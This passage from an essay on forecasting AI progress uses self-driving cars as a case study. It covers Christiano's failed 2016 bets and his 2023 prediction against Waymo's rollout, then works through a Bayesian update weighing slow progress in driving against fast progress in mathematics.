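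Sanders's fourth test combines how quickly cars learn to drive in new countries with how quickly they are deployed there. A car might learn British road signs in a few weeks and then wait two years for a permit. Regulation could therefore keep cars from spreading worldwide by 2030 even if they learn very quickly. Tests of how much local data a system needs, like Wayve's, are better evidence about learning than the number of countries with a service.

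### Christiano's bets on ten cities

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% that April, at 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

He lost them all. By July 2023, only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified. Cruise and Waymo also operated in San Francisco and a few other places, but with waiting lists, limited hours or small service areas.

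Christiano says he had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject and underestimated how far "pretty good" is from good enough to deploy. He now thinks 30% to 40% would have been reasonable given the evidence he had in 2016. He considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, because the date depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which hurt taxi services badly.

One failed prediction cannot show which of these probabilities was best. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Here, 60% scores 0.36, 30% scores 0.09 and 10% scores 0.01. But when an event does not happen, the lowest probability always gets the best score, even if the event nearly happened.

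Christiano's account of 2016 also differs from the impression given by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, which consists largely of public statements by executives. Seven of the 27 failed predictions are Musk's. Christiano remembers that most technical people were sceptical, and that the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars thought a 50% probability was crazy. If he is right, driving took much longer than its promoters promised but not much longer than most engineers expected. The delay would then be a good reason to distrust company announcements, but a weaker reason to distrust researchers' private estimates.

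In 2023 a reader asked him for a new prediction. He gave a median of 2.5 years, or about the end of January 2026, until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. If the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, his median was 3.5 years. He had raised both numbers by at least half a year within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take this as a sign of how unstable they were.

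Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in late February 2026, about a month after the first date he predicted, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). But riders in the four newest areas needed an invitation, and Waymo did not open one of them, San Antonio, to everyone until 14 October. The 2023 prediction was therefore too early by about a month, or by most of a year if invitation-only service does not count as public access.

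Christiano revisited the prediction in a 2026 comment, when Waymo listed 11 cities. He thought some of them still had waiting lists, and guessed that his first condition would be met slightly less than three years after he made the prediction. He expected the stricter condition to be met a little ahead of schedule. He wrote that self-driving had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but more slowly than he had expected, at around the 20th percentile of his own forecast.

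### Vigilance, perception and gradual deployment

Losing the bets made Christiano somewhat more sceptical about AI in general, but he does not accept that machines should solve driving long before engineering or science. Because of Moravec's paradox, he thinks driving could be at least as hard for a machine as engineering, and results in mathematics since 2023 support this view.

He also argues that driving depends unusually on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the driver's main task is to avoid a mistake in the rare hard one, because even a driver who handles most emergencies well may still kill somebody. A software engineer can test, reread and rethink code before anybody uses it. In many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as dangers. A scientist who misses most good ideas may still do very well by having one great one.

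The contrast is weaker for nursing or running a power grid, where one lapse can also do great harm.

In 2023 Christiano gave a probability of about 30% for transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. His figure is 75 times the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for a date ten years later, although the definitions differ. He thought 30% would also have been reasonable for his driving bet, but he noted that experts on self-driving cars tended to find that too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected tended to find 30% by 2033 too low.

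In a 2024 essay, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, Karpathy treated driverless taxis as an early example of what general AI will be like, and used them to forecast how it would be deployed rather than when it would arrive. He expected a gradual process in which machines first assist people, then do the whole job in a few places, and then spread as companies and the public adjust. One reader who replied to Christiano's post similarly expected AI assistants to be common long before AI could replace whole workers.

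Waymo's history fits this pattern. But Karpathy's inference is more convincing about the order of events than about their speed, because the automation of computer work can spread without new cars, depots or city permits.

### A worked update on driving and mathematics

Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from driving with the evidence from mathematics and programming. We can start with even odds that long tails of rare cases stall learned systems in every field. These odds and the other numbers below are invented for illustration.

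If the claim is true, a long delay in driving was very likely, say 90%. If it is false, driving might still have been slow for other reasons, such as the high cost of mistakes, so we can put the probability of a delay at 60%. After seeing the delay, the probability of the claim is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Fast progress in mathematics and programming would be surprising if long tails stalled everything, say 20% likely, and 60% likely otherwise. Starting from the new figure of 0.60:

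(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.33

Driving raised the probability only slightly, because a delay was fairly likely either way. Mathematics had a larger effect because the two likelihoods differ by a factor of three. But other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | After driving | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 33% |
| Start at 80% instead of 50% | 86% | 67% |
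| If the claim is false, a delay in driving was only 30% likely | 75% | 50% |
| The claim exempts work that a computer can check, so fast progress is 60% likely either way | 60% | 60% |

The last row matters most for the data-scarcity argument. Few of the argument's supporters accept the broad claim that long tails stall systems everywhere, and most would exempt mathematics. Success in mathematics is strong evidence against the broad claim but almost no evidence against a narrower one that exempts mathematics. A 33% probability for the broad claim also doesn't mean a 67% chance that AGI is near, since long tails could still stall most other work.

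The calculation also treats the two observations as independent once we know whether the claim is true, but they may not be. Suppose the claim is false, and progress in driving was slow because feedback on the road is hard to get. The same explanation predicts fast progress in mathematics, where feedback is easy to get. If the two observations always occurred together whenever the claim was false, their joint probability in that case would be 0.6 instead of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the final answer would drop from 33% to 23%.

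Dependence can also make the evidence for the claim look too strong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite four slow fields: driving, walking robots, medical scans and the simulated worm. If the four were independent and each had the same likelihoods as driving, together they would raise the probability from 50% to 84%. If all four were slow for the same reason, they would count as one observation and raise it only to 60%.
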